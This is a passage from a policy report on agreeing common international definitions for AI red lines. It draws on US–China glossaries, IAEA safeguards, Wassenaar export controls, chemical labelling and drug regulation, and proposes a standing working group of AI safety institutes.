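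Some American military terms had no Chinese equivalent. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts offered "command relationship" as the nearest concept to "chain of command". They had more trouble with "decision point", which for the Americans is a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese concept is the process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, assesses the situation and decides. The two sides could therefore agree that a human must be present "at the decision point" but differ on whether that meant a single moment or the whole process.

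Other terms exist in both languages but cover different cases. The last column of the table gives an example that separates the two definitions.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, and have proper training on a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as before a strike | An untrained operator confirms every strike: control only under the Chinese definition |
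| Autonomous weapon | Any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it | Divided into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons; the unacceptable kind has five features, one of which is that nobody can stop it | A weapon with a working off switch: autonomous for the Americans, but not "unacceptable" for the Chinese |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee a system | Humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene, or the system fails to operate as they intended | A delivery robot takes a wrong turn but obeys a command to stop: loss of control only under the Chinese definition |

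"Meaningful human control" is a difficult term partly because neither military uses it officially. The Chinese experts point out that scholars invented it, and the Americans also took their definition from scholars. Official US policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The entry on autonomous weapons shows how a definition can decide the scope of a limit before anyone negotiates it. The five features come from a Chinese government working paper. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a ban on unacceptable weapons would cover very few, because an army could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch. Governments that signed such a ban without comparing definitions could each believe they had agreed to something different.

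Loss of control matters most for AI red lines, since it was one of the two dangers that ministers named in Seoul. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military lawyer Li Qiang found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese literature. He started from the ordinary meaning of "control" and treated its absence as loss of control. He also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to support the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. By analogy, a company that gave an AI agent a goal and let it choose its own steps might have overall control of the agent but not effective control of each step.

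Li's entry also covers a danger that the Seoul ministers treated separately. Following China's AI Safety Governance Framework, it includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might get this knowledge from an AI system. An institute that matched Chinese and Western texts by their headings would put this under systems escaping human control, although it concerns misuse by people. The entry also lists missiles where Western texts list radiological weapons. The English translation contains the phrase "Without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese. Someone reviewing only the Chinese or only the English would probably have missed this.

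Definitions with numbers can also cause problems. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. In the US, 20% of the population is almost 70 million people, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same term for the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Because the experts' threshold is a percentage, permanent harm to 100,000 people would be catastrophic in Iceland but not in the US.

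The work slowed as it moved from military hardware terms to risk terms. The first Chinese instalment had 26 entries. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 each side added one more. The experts haven't explained why the pace changed. The reasons may have been practical, but the two sides also had the least official language to draw on for risk terms.

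Before publishing any definitions, the experts had already agreed on one limit, that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A red line therefore does not always need a glossary first. A glossary matters more when a limit depends on degree, as with "meaningful" control or "significant" uplift. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, but there is no public sign that they have adopted either glossary.

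### The OSCE's exchange of national terms

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and the US, chose a less demanding method. In 2013 its members adopted measures to reduce the risk of conflict arising from cyber incidents. Under one of these, each state can submit a list of cyber terms it has chosen, with its own definitions, and nobody merges the lists. The members also aimed to produce a consensus glossary in the longer term, but none is publicly known.

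States can begin such an exchange before they agree on a single definition, and it preserves disagreements that a joint text might hide. But a state can omit the terms it would rather not explain, and readers have to compare the definitions themselves. For AI, the inventory of thresholds already resembles such an exchange. An institute would add to it by supplying cases that fall under one definition but not another.

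### Whether a glossary replaces progress

Critics judged the P5 talks against the five states' 2010 promise to take "concrete steps" towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons. *The P5 Process* (Street, 2015) argued that a world without these weapons would require changing "the rules of the game". Agreeing definitions does not change those rules, yet the five described their glossary as "an important step" in carrying out the part of the 2010 action plan on transparency and mutual confidence. This supports the charge that governments can use a glossary to appear to make progress.

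The charge is less convincing if it means that the glossary replaced disarmament. A working group that met four times in 13 months is unlikely to have taken effort away from cutting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of the Possible*, written before the 2015 review conference, argues that even small initiatives could lay the groundwork for more ambitious ones if relations between the nuclear powers improved. Relations have since worsened, so the argument remains untested.

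Another defence is that shared words prevent misunderstandings in a crisis. Suppose a Chinese official told an American counterpart that the military had "lost control" of an AI system. By the Chinese definition, the system could be malfunctioning but its operators still able to shut it down, whereas the American definition would mean that nobody could direct or oversee it. An American who knew both definitions would ask which was meant before reacting.

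This benefit is plausible, but there is no publicly documented case of any of the four efforts providing it. That is only weak evidence against it, since a misunderstanding that never happened would leave little trace. In practice, the officials handling a crisis might not know the definitions, especially those in the American and Chinese glossaries, which have no official standing. An institute could reduce this problem by using the agreed terms in its routine test reports, so that officials already knew them when something went wrong.

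The speed of the EU–US project is a poor guide to how quickly institutes could define red lines, because most of its 65 terms, such as "chatbot" and "neural network", impose no obligation on anyone. A red lines glossary would consist mostly of words like "threshold", "harm" and "significant", which earlier groups left out, defined without attaching consequences, or published in two versions. The institutes should expect to fail on some of these, and could list the failures in each edition, as the EU and the US did with their pending terms. The list should include every term they planned to define but didn't, so that none is dropped unnoticed, as "risk threshold" was.

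## Technical limits kept up by standing bodies

Nuclear inspectors, export officials, chemical manufacturers and drug safety staff all use terms that an international body defines and updates. They have to apply these terms to real cases and reach a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a missing amount of plutonium reaches the limit or whether an exporter needs a licence. Nobody had to do this with the P5's glossary or the one by the EU and the US. The record of these regimes therefore includes what happened when an agreed definition turned out to be wrong, too expensive to change or too hard to apply.

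### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that a state could build a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because a state would have to process the material further before using it in a weapon.

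The IAEA's definition resembles the not-excluded rule for biological uplift, since under both, doubt is a reason for caution. But the IAEA settled the question once by choosing a number, so its inspectors don't have to decide it again at every site.

The model agreement that diplomats negotiated for countries without nuclear weapons refers to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but gives no figures for either. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the task of setting them later fell to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 1977 the panel recommended values for how much material counts as significant, how soon inspectors should detect a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

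According to the IAEA Bulletin, the panel provisionally confirmed quantities that the agency's staff already used. In a safeguards guide from the early 1980s, the IAEA cites a 1967 UN report for the amount of material needed for one device, including unavoidable manufacturing losses. The agency set its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the same weights. It acknowledges in the guide that its detection goals could not be deduced from physics alone and that policy had played a part in them.

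Governments would not have to amend the Non-Proliferation Treaty to change a significant quantity. The IAEA described the values as provisional guidelines. It presented them to its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, in its safeguards report for 1977, and could presumably present new ones in the same way. According to the introduction to an earlier edition, the glossary "has no legal status" and is not meant for settling disputes about definitions (IAEA, 2001). Governments have nonetheless treated the definition as agreed. Hansard (1990) records a British energy minister telling Parliament that the agency's member states accepted it.

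The provisional values are still in use almost fifty years later, although critics have long considered them too high. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were not technically defensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA acknowledged in its guide that states with advanced weapons technology could build a weapon with less, but treated them as special cases it did not need to consider.

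Cost helps explain why the values have stayed the same. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the quantity helps determine how often inspectors must visit. Halving the value for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections from an agency chronically short of money, so member states find any change politically difficult. If inspections rose in the same proportion, the cut that Cochran wanted would require about eight times as many. Setting the value is therefore a budget decision as well as a technical one. AI institutes would face a similar pressure if crossing a threshold obliged them to run expensive tests.

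The IAEA also distinguishes the amount it wants to detect from the amount it can detect at a particular site. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies at a reactor, but they have to measure plutonium at a plant that handles it as powder or liquid. The agency put the usual uncertainty of these measurements in the early 1980s at about 1% of the total. At a large plant, 1% of the material can be more than a significant quantity, so the IAEA set looser goals for some sites, based on what it could achieve there.

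Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that by 1994 the records of a fuel plant at Tokaimura, Japan, showed about 69 kg more plutonium than anyone had measured. That is more than eight times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg. Powder had been sticking to the equipment, and the operator's system for measuring it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. The IAEA therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that at least 8 kg had gone elsewhere.

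The IAEA asked the operator to open the equipment and remove the plutonium so that the agency could measure it properly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. Nobody had disputed the threshold, but the IAEA had been unable to measure precisely enough to apply it and had no quick way to make the operator help.

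The agency once had a formal standard for large plants based on what their measurements could detect, but it had dropped the term for this standard from its criteria by 1991. Some observers saw this as a tightening of the rules, but Lyman thought it could also have been a way to hide how poor the measurements were. An AI institute could similarly hide a test's weakness by publishing a strict threshold without disclosing how large an effect the test could miss.

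### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on exports of conventional weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 42 participating states at the end of 2017. The states keep common lists of items to control, but each decides under its own law whether to license an export. A group of technical experts discusses proposed changes to the lists during the year, and the states adopt changes by consensus at a plenary meeting in December. A small secretariat in Vienna supports the work.

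In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. The term covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

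The intended targets were commercial spying tools such as FinFisher. But defenders must also bypass protections and make programs run in unintended ways to find and demonstrate flaws. The definition described what software does without regard to who uses it or why. Just Security warned that the new language "does not clearly accomplish what the proponents intended", and that governments would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher but not vulnerability information or automatic updaters.

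The US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the definition in 2015, and security companies objected at once. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and others complained that the definition included ordinary security products, which modify a system's code to protect it. The control on technology worried researchers even more because it would have covered sample code that proves a flaw is real.

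SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* gives examples of everyday work at risk. Researchers often report flaws to a software company's anonymous email address for such reports, without knowing who will read them. If a foreign employee opened the message, the researcher might have exported controlled technology without a licence. A company might also have been unable to share information about an attack with its offices abroad in time to help them.

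Officials elsewhere understood the same text more narrowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists*, a set of slides on the changes from 2012 to 2016, lists malware samples and reports of flaws submitted for a reward as outside the entry's controls. The entry controlled commercial penetration-testing software, which tests a network's defences by attacking it, but not open-source versions, because the lists exempt anything in the public domain.

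Export-control rules that exempt publicly available technology would be perverse for AI. Of two models with the same abilities, the one anybody could download could be exempt while the other was restricted. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publishing a model's weights doubles the expected cyber harm compared with offering the model through a public service. Anyone who borrowed export-control language for an AI red line would have to remove the exemption first.

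The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the US took the problem back to the other members. Two outside specialists in reporting flaws and responding to attacks joined the experts' meetings from June 2016, as one of them recounts in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In April 2017, the software industry association BSA was still calling for more effort to make the controls "reach only their intended targets" (BSA, 2017). The members did not reach an agreement until December 2017.

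The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* shows that the members corrected the entry by adding notes and two definitions. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both definitions depend on why the information is exchanged, and both require the recipients to be responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the attack. Another note conditionally exempts software that only provides updates. According to CyberScoop, security researchers and the White House's cybersecurity coordinator welcomed the changes.

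The repair worked by adding purpose and recipient, which the original definition had left out. Any AI threshold that refers only to ability has the same gap, since defenders can also use the hacking skills of a model like Mythos Preview. Such a threshold can still be sensible if crossing it leads to safeguards that still give defenders access, but it causes the Wassenaar problem if it leads to a ban.

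The episode also shows how far implementation can lag behind agreement. The EU's intrusion software controls were in force at the end of 2014. The US did not issue a final version until October 2021, and it took effect the following March. For about seven years, a definition that both had accepted was law in the EU but not in the US.

The need for consensus has since become a more serious obstacle. Western officials have blamed Russia, a member of the arrangement, for blocking updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several governments that wanted to act quickly responded by introducing similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chips through their own laws, outside the common lists.

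### Chemical hazards

The UN's Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals, or GHS, sets common criteria for how dangerous a chemical is and what its label must show. It divides hazards into classes, such as flammable liquids or acute toxicity, and most classes into numbered categories, with 1 the most severe. Each category has its own warning text and often a symbol. Many of the boundaries are numerical limits on properties that a laboratory can measure. For flammable liquids, the main property is the flash point, the lowest temperature at which the liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite.

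A UN sub-committee of government experts maintains the GHS, and staff from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe serve as its secretariat. The sub-committee meets in Geneva, usually twice a year, and works in two-year cycles. Governments submit proposals, industry and other groups take part as observers, and a parent committee adopts the agreed amendments at the end of each cycle. The UN then publishes a complete new edition. The first came out in 2003 and the eleventh revised edition in 2025.

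The GHS is not binding. Countries bring it into force through their own laws on workplaces, consumer products and transport. Under its "building block" rule, they can choose which classes and categories to adopt, but they are supposed to use the common criteria unchanged for each category they adopt.

This is why one chemical can still carry different labels. Category 4 flammable liquids have flash points above 60°C and up to 93°C. The American workplace rules include this category, but the EU's regulation stops at Category 3. A liquid with a flash point of 80°C therefore needs a flammability warning in an American factory but not in the EU. The EU also requires a warning for harm to aquatic life, while the American workplace regulator left out that whole class of hazards because protecting the environment is not its job.

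A safety officer can see the reason for such a difference, because both labels come from the same measurement and anyone can look up which blocks a country has adopted. But when two AI developers reach different verdicts on a model, outsiders often can't tell whether the companies used different thresholds, different tests or different versions of the model.

Regular revisions have allowed the system to fix categories that were too broad. Category 1 for flammable gases used to include some newer refrigerants that are hard to ignite and burn slowly, so they carried the same "extremely flammable" warning as propane. The 2017 edition split the category in two and gave the less flammable gases a milder warning.

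Countries then adopted the correction at different speeds. The EU required the new categories from October 2020, but the American workplace regulator did not adopt them until May 2024, after the UN had published three more editions. In the meantime, the EU and the US could describe the same cylinder of refrigerant differently while both following the GHS. A common AI threshold that changed every few months would have a worse version of this problem, unless laws automatically referred to its latest edition. Legislators may be reluctant to give a foreign or international committee that much influence over their law.

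The common system is meant as a minimum, so countries can also go further. In 2023 the EU added classes of its own, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones, and then sought to have the UN sub-committee consider them. In the meantime, however, exporters have to label the same product according to two sets of rules.

### Medicines

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry to agree on technical requirements for medicines. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the US founded it in 1990, and other countries' regulators have joined since. It has a secretariat in Geneva. Its guidelines cover topics such as running clinical trials and testing whether medicines stay stable in storage.

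Each guideline goes through five steps, after the members have agreed to take up the subject:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document.
2. The members confirm that they agree on the document, and the regulators endorse it as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
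5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law or guidance.

Companies help write the ICH's guidelines, but only regulators adopt them. This division would suit AI thresholds, because developers know the most about their own models but also have the most to gain from a lenient limit. A regulator can become a full member of the ICH only after implementing three basic guidelines, on the stability of medicines, the manufacture of their active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials.

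The ICH's process is thorough but slow. Its guideline on clinical trials dates from 1996, and academic researchers complained that it encouraged the same burdensome checks for low-risk trials as for high-risk ones. The ICH amended the guideline in 2016, began a complete rewrite in 2019 and adopted the main part of the new version in January 2025. Anthropic published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in six months of 2026, so a body that took more than five years over one text could not keep up with the developers' own thresholds.

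The ICH uses a much faster procedure for vocabulary. Its Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) gives regulators and companies a common way to record side effects. Before it existed, American, European and Japanese regulators used different dictionaries, so staff had to recode reports that crossed borders. MedDRA has five levels, with more than 80,000 terms at the lowest. For example, "feeling queasy" belongs under "nausea", which belongs to a group of symptoms within gastrointestinal disorders.

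A paid organisation maintains the dictionary under the supervision of an ICH committee. Companies pay a subscription that rises with their revenue, while regulators use the dictionary for free. Any subscriber can request a change, and the organisation's medical staff decide whether to accept it.

Accepted changes can take longer to appear if they would cause more disruption. Simple changes, such as a new term at one of the two lowest levels, can go into either of the year's two releases, in March or September. Changes to the upper levels go only into the March release, and subscribers can comment on them first. Users switch to each new version on a common date about two months after its release, so that senders and receivers of reports use the same terms.

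The maintainers mark outdated or ambiguous lowest-level terms as no longer current instead of deleting them, so that staff stop using them for new reports but can still read old reports. Nothing comparable exists for AI thresholds, so readers of an old report have to work out from its date which wording its author meant.

MedDRA's maintainers can also update it outside its regular schedule. In April 2020 they reissued the latest version with terms for COVID-19, so that doctors and companies would not have to improvise their own until the September release.

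The dictionary is so precise that companies can record the same condition under different terms. One might record a patient's liver damage as jaundice, another as hepatitis and a third as an abnormal blood test. All three could be correct, but a regulator who searched for only one term would miss cases recorded under the other two. The ICH and a council of international medical organisations solved this by creating standard searches that collect all the terms relevant to a condition, without making everyone use the same one. An AI glossary could include similar groupings, so that a search for evidence on loss of control also finds tests of sabotage, deception and self-replication.

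### What these regimes had

The table compares the conditions that helped the four regimes with the situation for AI red lines at the start of December 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | Wassenaar Arrangement | GHS | ICH and MedDRA | AI red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something stable to measure | Mass of material | No; depends on what software does and why people share it | Often, such as a flash point | No; staff match reports to terms | Training compute, which is only a rough guide to danger |
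| Right to check | International inspectors, under agreements with states | National export officials | National inspectors | National drug regulators | Voluntary access in most countries; legal powers in the EU |
| Paid staff | IAEA secretariat and inspectors | Small secretariat in Vienna | UN staff in Geneva | ICH secretariat; MedDRA's maintainers | The UK coordinates the Network; no staff are publicly known to maintain common definitions |
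| Legal hook | Safeguards agreements | National export laws | National labelling and transport laws | Drug approval and duties to report side effects | Separate laws with different triggers |
| Routine for change | Expert advice to the IAEA; main values unchanged since the 1970s | Yearly, by consensus | New edition every two years | Five steps for guidelines; two dictionary releases a year | None in common |

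Wassenaar and MedDRA both worked without a stable physical quantity, so one was not essential. But MedDRA's terms set no limit, and Wassenaar's members had to correct their definition after four years. All four regimes had a link to the law and someone paid to maintain the text. AI red lines could gain both without any scientific progress, but they may never have a quantity as dependable as mass.

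Nuclear safeguards are in some ways the least apt comparison for AI, though the most tempting. Different laboratories can weigh the same plutonium and get the same result, but a model's score depends on the test harness, the token budget and the number of attempts. Plutonium is also hard to make and can't be copied, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The IAEA counts nuclear material to find out whether any is missing, but an inventory of model weights wouldn't reveal a theft, because the original would still be in place.

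The nuclear regime also checks the strongest powers least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, under agreements these states offered voluntarily. An AI regime with the same exemption would leave out the US and China, where most leading developers are based.

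Export controls apply when something crosses a border, but a developer can cause the harms that AI red lines concern without exporting anything, for instance by losing control of a model inside its own data centre or by selling access to criminals in its own country. Licensing officers also review one transaction and one buyer at a time, whereas a developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone at once.

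A chemical label works because the danger comes mostly from the substance and the person handling it can act on the warning. Gloves and ventilation make many toxic liquids safe enough to use. The people most at risk from a model that helps make weapons are not its users and would never see a label. Countries can also tolerate differences in chemical labels fairly easily, since a missing warning in one country rarely endangers people in another. If one country left biological weapons out of its AI red lines, every other country would share the risk.

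Medicines offer the best model for procedure but the weakest for substance. Drug companies accept the ICH's guidelines because they can't sell a medicine without a regulator's approval, but most AI developers need no such approval to release a model. MedDRA's maintainers also learn which terms are missing or confusing from a constant supply of real reports. Red lines concern events that have mostly not happened, so the maintainers of an AI glossary would have to learn from test results, near misses and invented cases.

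## Setting up and running a standing working group

At the start of December 2026, there was no public sign that any body had taken on a common glossary of AI red lines. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), from a remote meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron called on 9 November, is the nearest thing to a mandate for one. Its signatories, listed as nine heads of state or government and nine companies, commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and see value in classifying incidents the same way.

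All of this requires shared definitions, but the declaration does not mention thresholds or red lines, and the signatories gave nobody the job of defining them. They recognise only that existing networks, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can help make test results comparable. Four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. BetaKit points out that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

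The signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise could still be useful to a working group. If the British government recognised a common definition as such a standard, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would already have promised to follow it. But the promise is only political, and Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* reports that AI100, a research project that reviews AI's effects on society, found that declarations from earlier AI meetings had neither legal force nor any effect as norms.

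Three developers may write common definitions before any government does. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises.

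That overlaps heavily with what a working group would do. But SAFA's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether. If the institutes wait, they may end up editing definitions written by three of the companies they test.

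### What the US and China would accept

The US government opposes international rules on AI but is willing to compare testing methods with China. President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nonetheless expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also confirmed that they will set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials might therefore join a group that defines what a test measures, but they would probably not join one that told developers when to stop.

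The U.S. and Chinese governments do not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced in September that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese state television still calls the forum an AI dialogue. It also reported that Trump had ordered his government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (陈, 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*).

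Many researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) only for systems far more capable than people, so a Chinese official who received an American alert about an "SI incident" might think that such a system existed, when the alert concerned an ordinary agent that had broken into a website. A glossary could prevent this misunderstanding by describing each system by what it did and listing the two governments' names for the technology as equivalents.

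The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body with links to the Ministry of State Security. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, dates his article to 28 September. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to fix a line between safe and unsafe, so he would rather have the two countries track how risks change and agree on a level of response for each stage. They would first need to agree on what counts as a dangerous degree of autonomy, a security incident, or a situation in which a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its models or adopt the other's policies.

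In *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, 최 presents this as an alternative to abstract red lines. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an agreed point at which training must stop is a red line in the conditional sense that most developers use, even if the parties move it later. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李, another director at CICIR, calls on the two countries to draw red lines around high-risk behaviour.

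Neither writer speaks for the Chinese government. President Xi has warned of a "loss of control", but an analyst in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* says Xi's government rejects calls to slow AI development and sees them as an American attempt to stay ahead. Liu's third term, about stopping training, is therefore likely to be the hardest for both governments.

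### What campaigners want

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for limits that governments can enforce. In December 2025, one of its organisers, The Future Society, held a meeting in London with 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from safety institutes, developers, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that many of them feared red lines would stay symbolic unless someone could verify compliance. They wanted standards bodies, regulators and institutes to work together to write international testing standards.

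The participants broadly agreed that governments should align their rules step by step, through existing coalitions and laws, instead of waiting for a treaty. Governments could write red lines into public purchasing, financing terms and rules for particular industries. A working group with no power of its own could still be useful, because an official who writes a purchasing contract needs a definition to cite. The participants also expected any limit on self-improvement to look arbitrary, and a glossary won't change that.

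### Possible hosts

None of the candidates has broad membership, skilled testers, access to models and the power to bind developers.

| Host | Members | Relevant expertise | Access to models | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU; the US but not China | Testing frontier models | Through members' arrangements with developers | None, though members can use its definitions |
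| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | Writing technical terms | None of its own | None until a law or contract cites a standard |
| European standards bodies | European national standards bodies | Standards that support EU law | None of their own | Strong in the EU, where following a recognised standard counts as evidence of compliance |
| OECD | 38 countries; the US but not China | Definitions of AI systems and incidents | None of its own; companies report voluntarily | Its recommendations do not bind members |
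| UN | Almost all countries | A scientific panel that assesses evidence | None of its own | The Security Council could bind states, but the US and China can each veto |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Officials, with national testers if invited | Through each country's own arrangements | Each could bind its own developers by law |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Building and testing models | The best of any candidate | Only over companies that join |

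The Network is the best place to start because its members run the tests that a definition has to work with. The US is already a member, which matters more for this task than how many countries take part. The Network will also soon need terms for what agents do, since its next guidance will focus on agents.

American and Chinese experts sit on the same AI committee at ISO and its partner IEC, which write international technical standards, and the committee has already published a standard on AI terminology. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, by which time the tests behind a threshold may be useless. The committee would therefore be a good place to standardise terms that rarely change, such as "baseline" or "uplift", once the Network has tried them out, while the institutes should remain responsible for levels and tests.

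China's absence is the Network's main weakness as a host. Inviting Chinese experts as observers would be the simplest remedy, but the US might refuse. The American center could instead take the Network's drafts into the US–China dialogue, where Bessent wants to discuss testing. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026) describes an American proposal for a US–China working group of officials, companies and researchers that would compare tests and ways of controlling risks. If the two governments set one up, it could review the same cases as the Network and report where its verdicts differ from the Network's.

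The UK could then give the results a wider audience when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent there, and both the US and China are members.

### Mandate and seats

The working group described from here on is a proposal, and no institute has adopted it.

The group could define terms, choose tests and publish a recommended level for each danger. Each government would decide whether to adopt the level and what developers must do after crossing it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar reservation after the Paris meeting when she said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A mandate limited to vocabulary would be easier to agree on but more likely to produce another unused glossary, while one to set binding limits would satisfy campaigners but lose US support.

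Developers should help draft entries but not vote on them, the same division of work that the ICH uses for medicines. Their seats should not all go to the companies behind SAFA. A developer of open-weight models would notice if a definition depended on someone being able to switch a model off, and a smaller company would notice if a test cost more than it could afford.

The group also needs outside experts, such as academic biologists or hospital security chiefs, because they don't have to defend past decisions about particular models, as officials and developers do. It could reserve a third of its drafting seats for these experts, pay them for their time and publish their financial interests. Without pay, only those with a sponsor could afford to attend regularly.

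### Consensus or recorded dissent

Full consensus gives a definition more authority, but each extra member makes it harder to reach. If each of the Network's ten members independently had a 90% chance of accepting a sensible draft, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If eight acceptances were enough, the draft would pass 93% of the time. Governments influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why groups that need unanimity tend to drop or blur difficult terms.

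Requiring agreement from eight out of ten members would let the group keep precise wording. Any member that disagreed would have to publish its own wording and an example of a model that the two texts would classify differently, so that readers would know what the dispute was about. A member could not block an entry with only a general objection.

But a majority shouldn't be able to impose a level. A common floor can apply only to the members that adopt it, and the entry should name them. An official in Singapore could then see whether Japan and the US used the same level, and a company could not claim that a level was universal when only six members had accepted it.

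### The confidential annex

Publishing some details of an evaluation would help an attacker, and publishing others would spoil the test. If the questions in a biology test became public, developers might accidentally train on them, which would inflate their models' scores. In a paper that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, and hold back only sensitive material such as biological or cyber datasets and ways of defeating safeguards.

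A working group could apply that principle by putting the user, baseline, outcome, level and decision rule in the public entry, and the practice tasks and test materials in the annex. An outsider would then know what a verdict meant without being able to repeat the test. Only institutes that run the test would need the annex, so ten governments wouldn't all have to store dangerous biology test materials.

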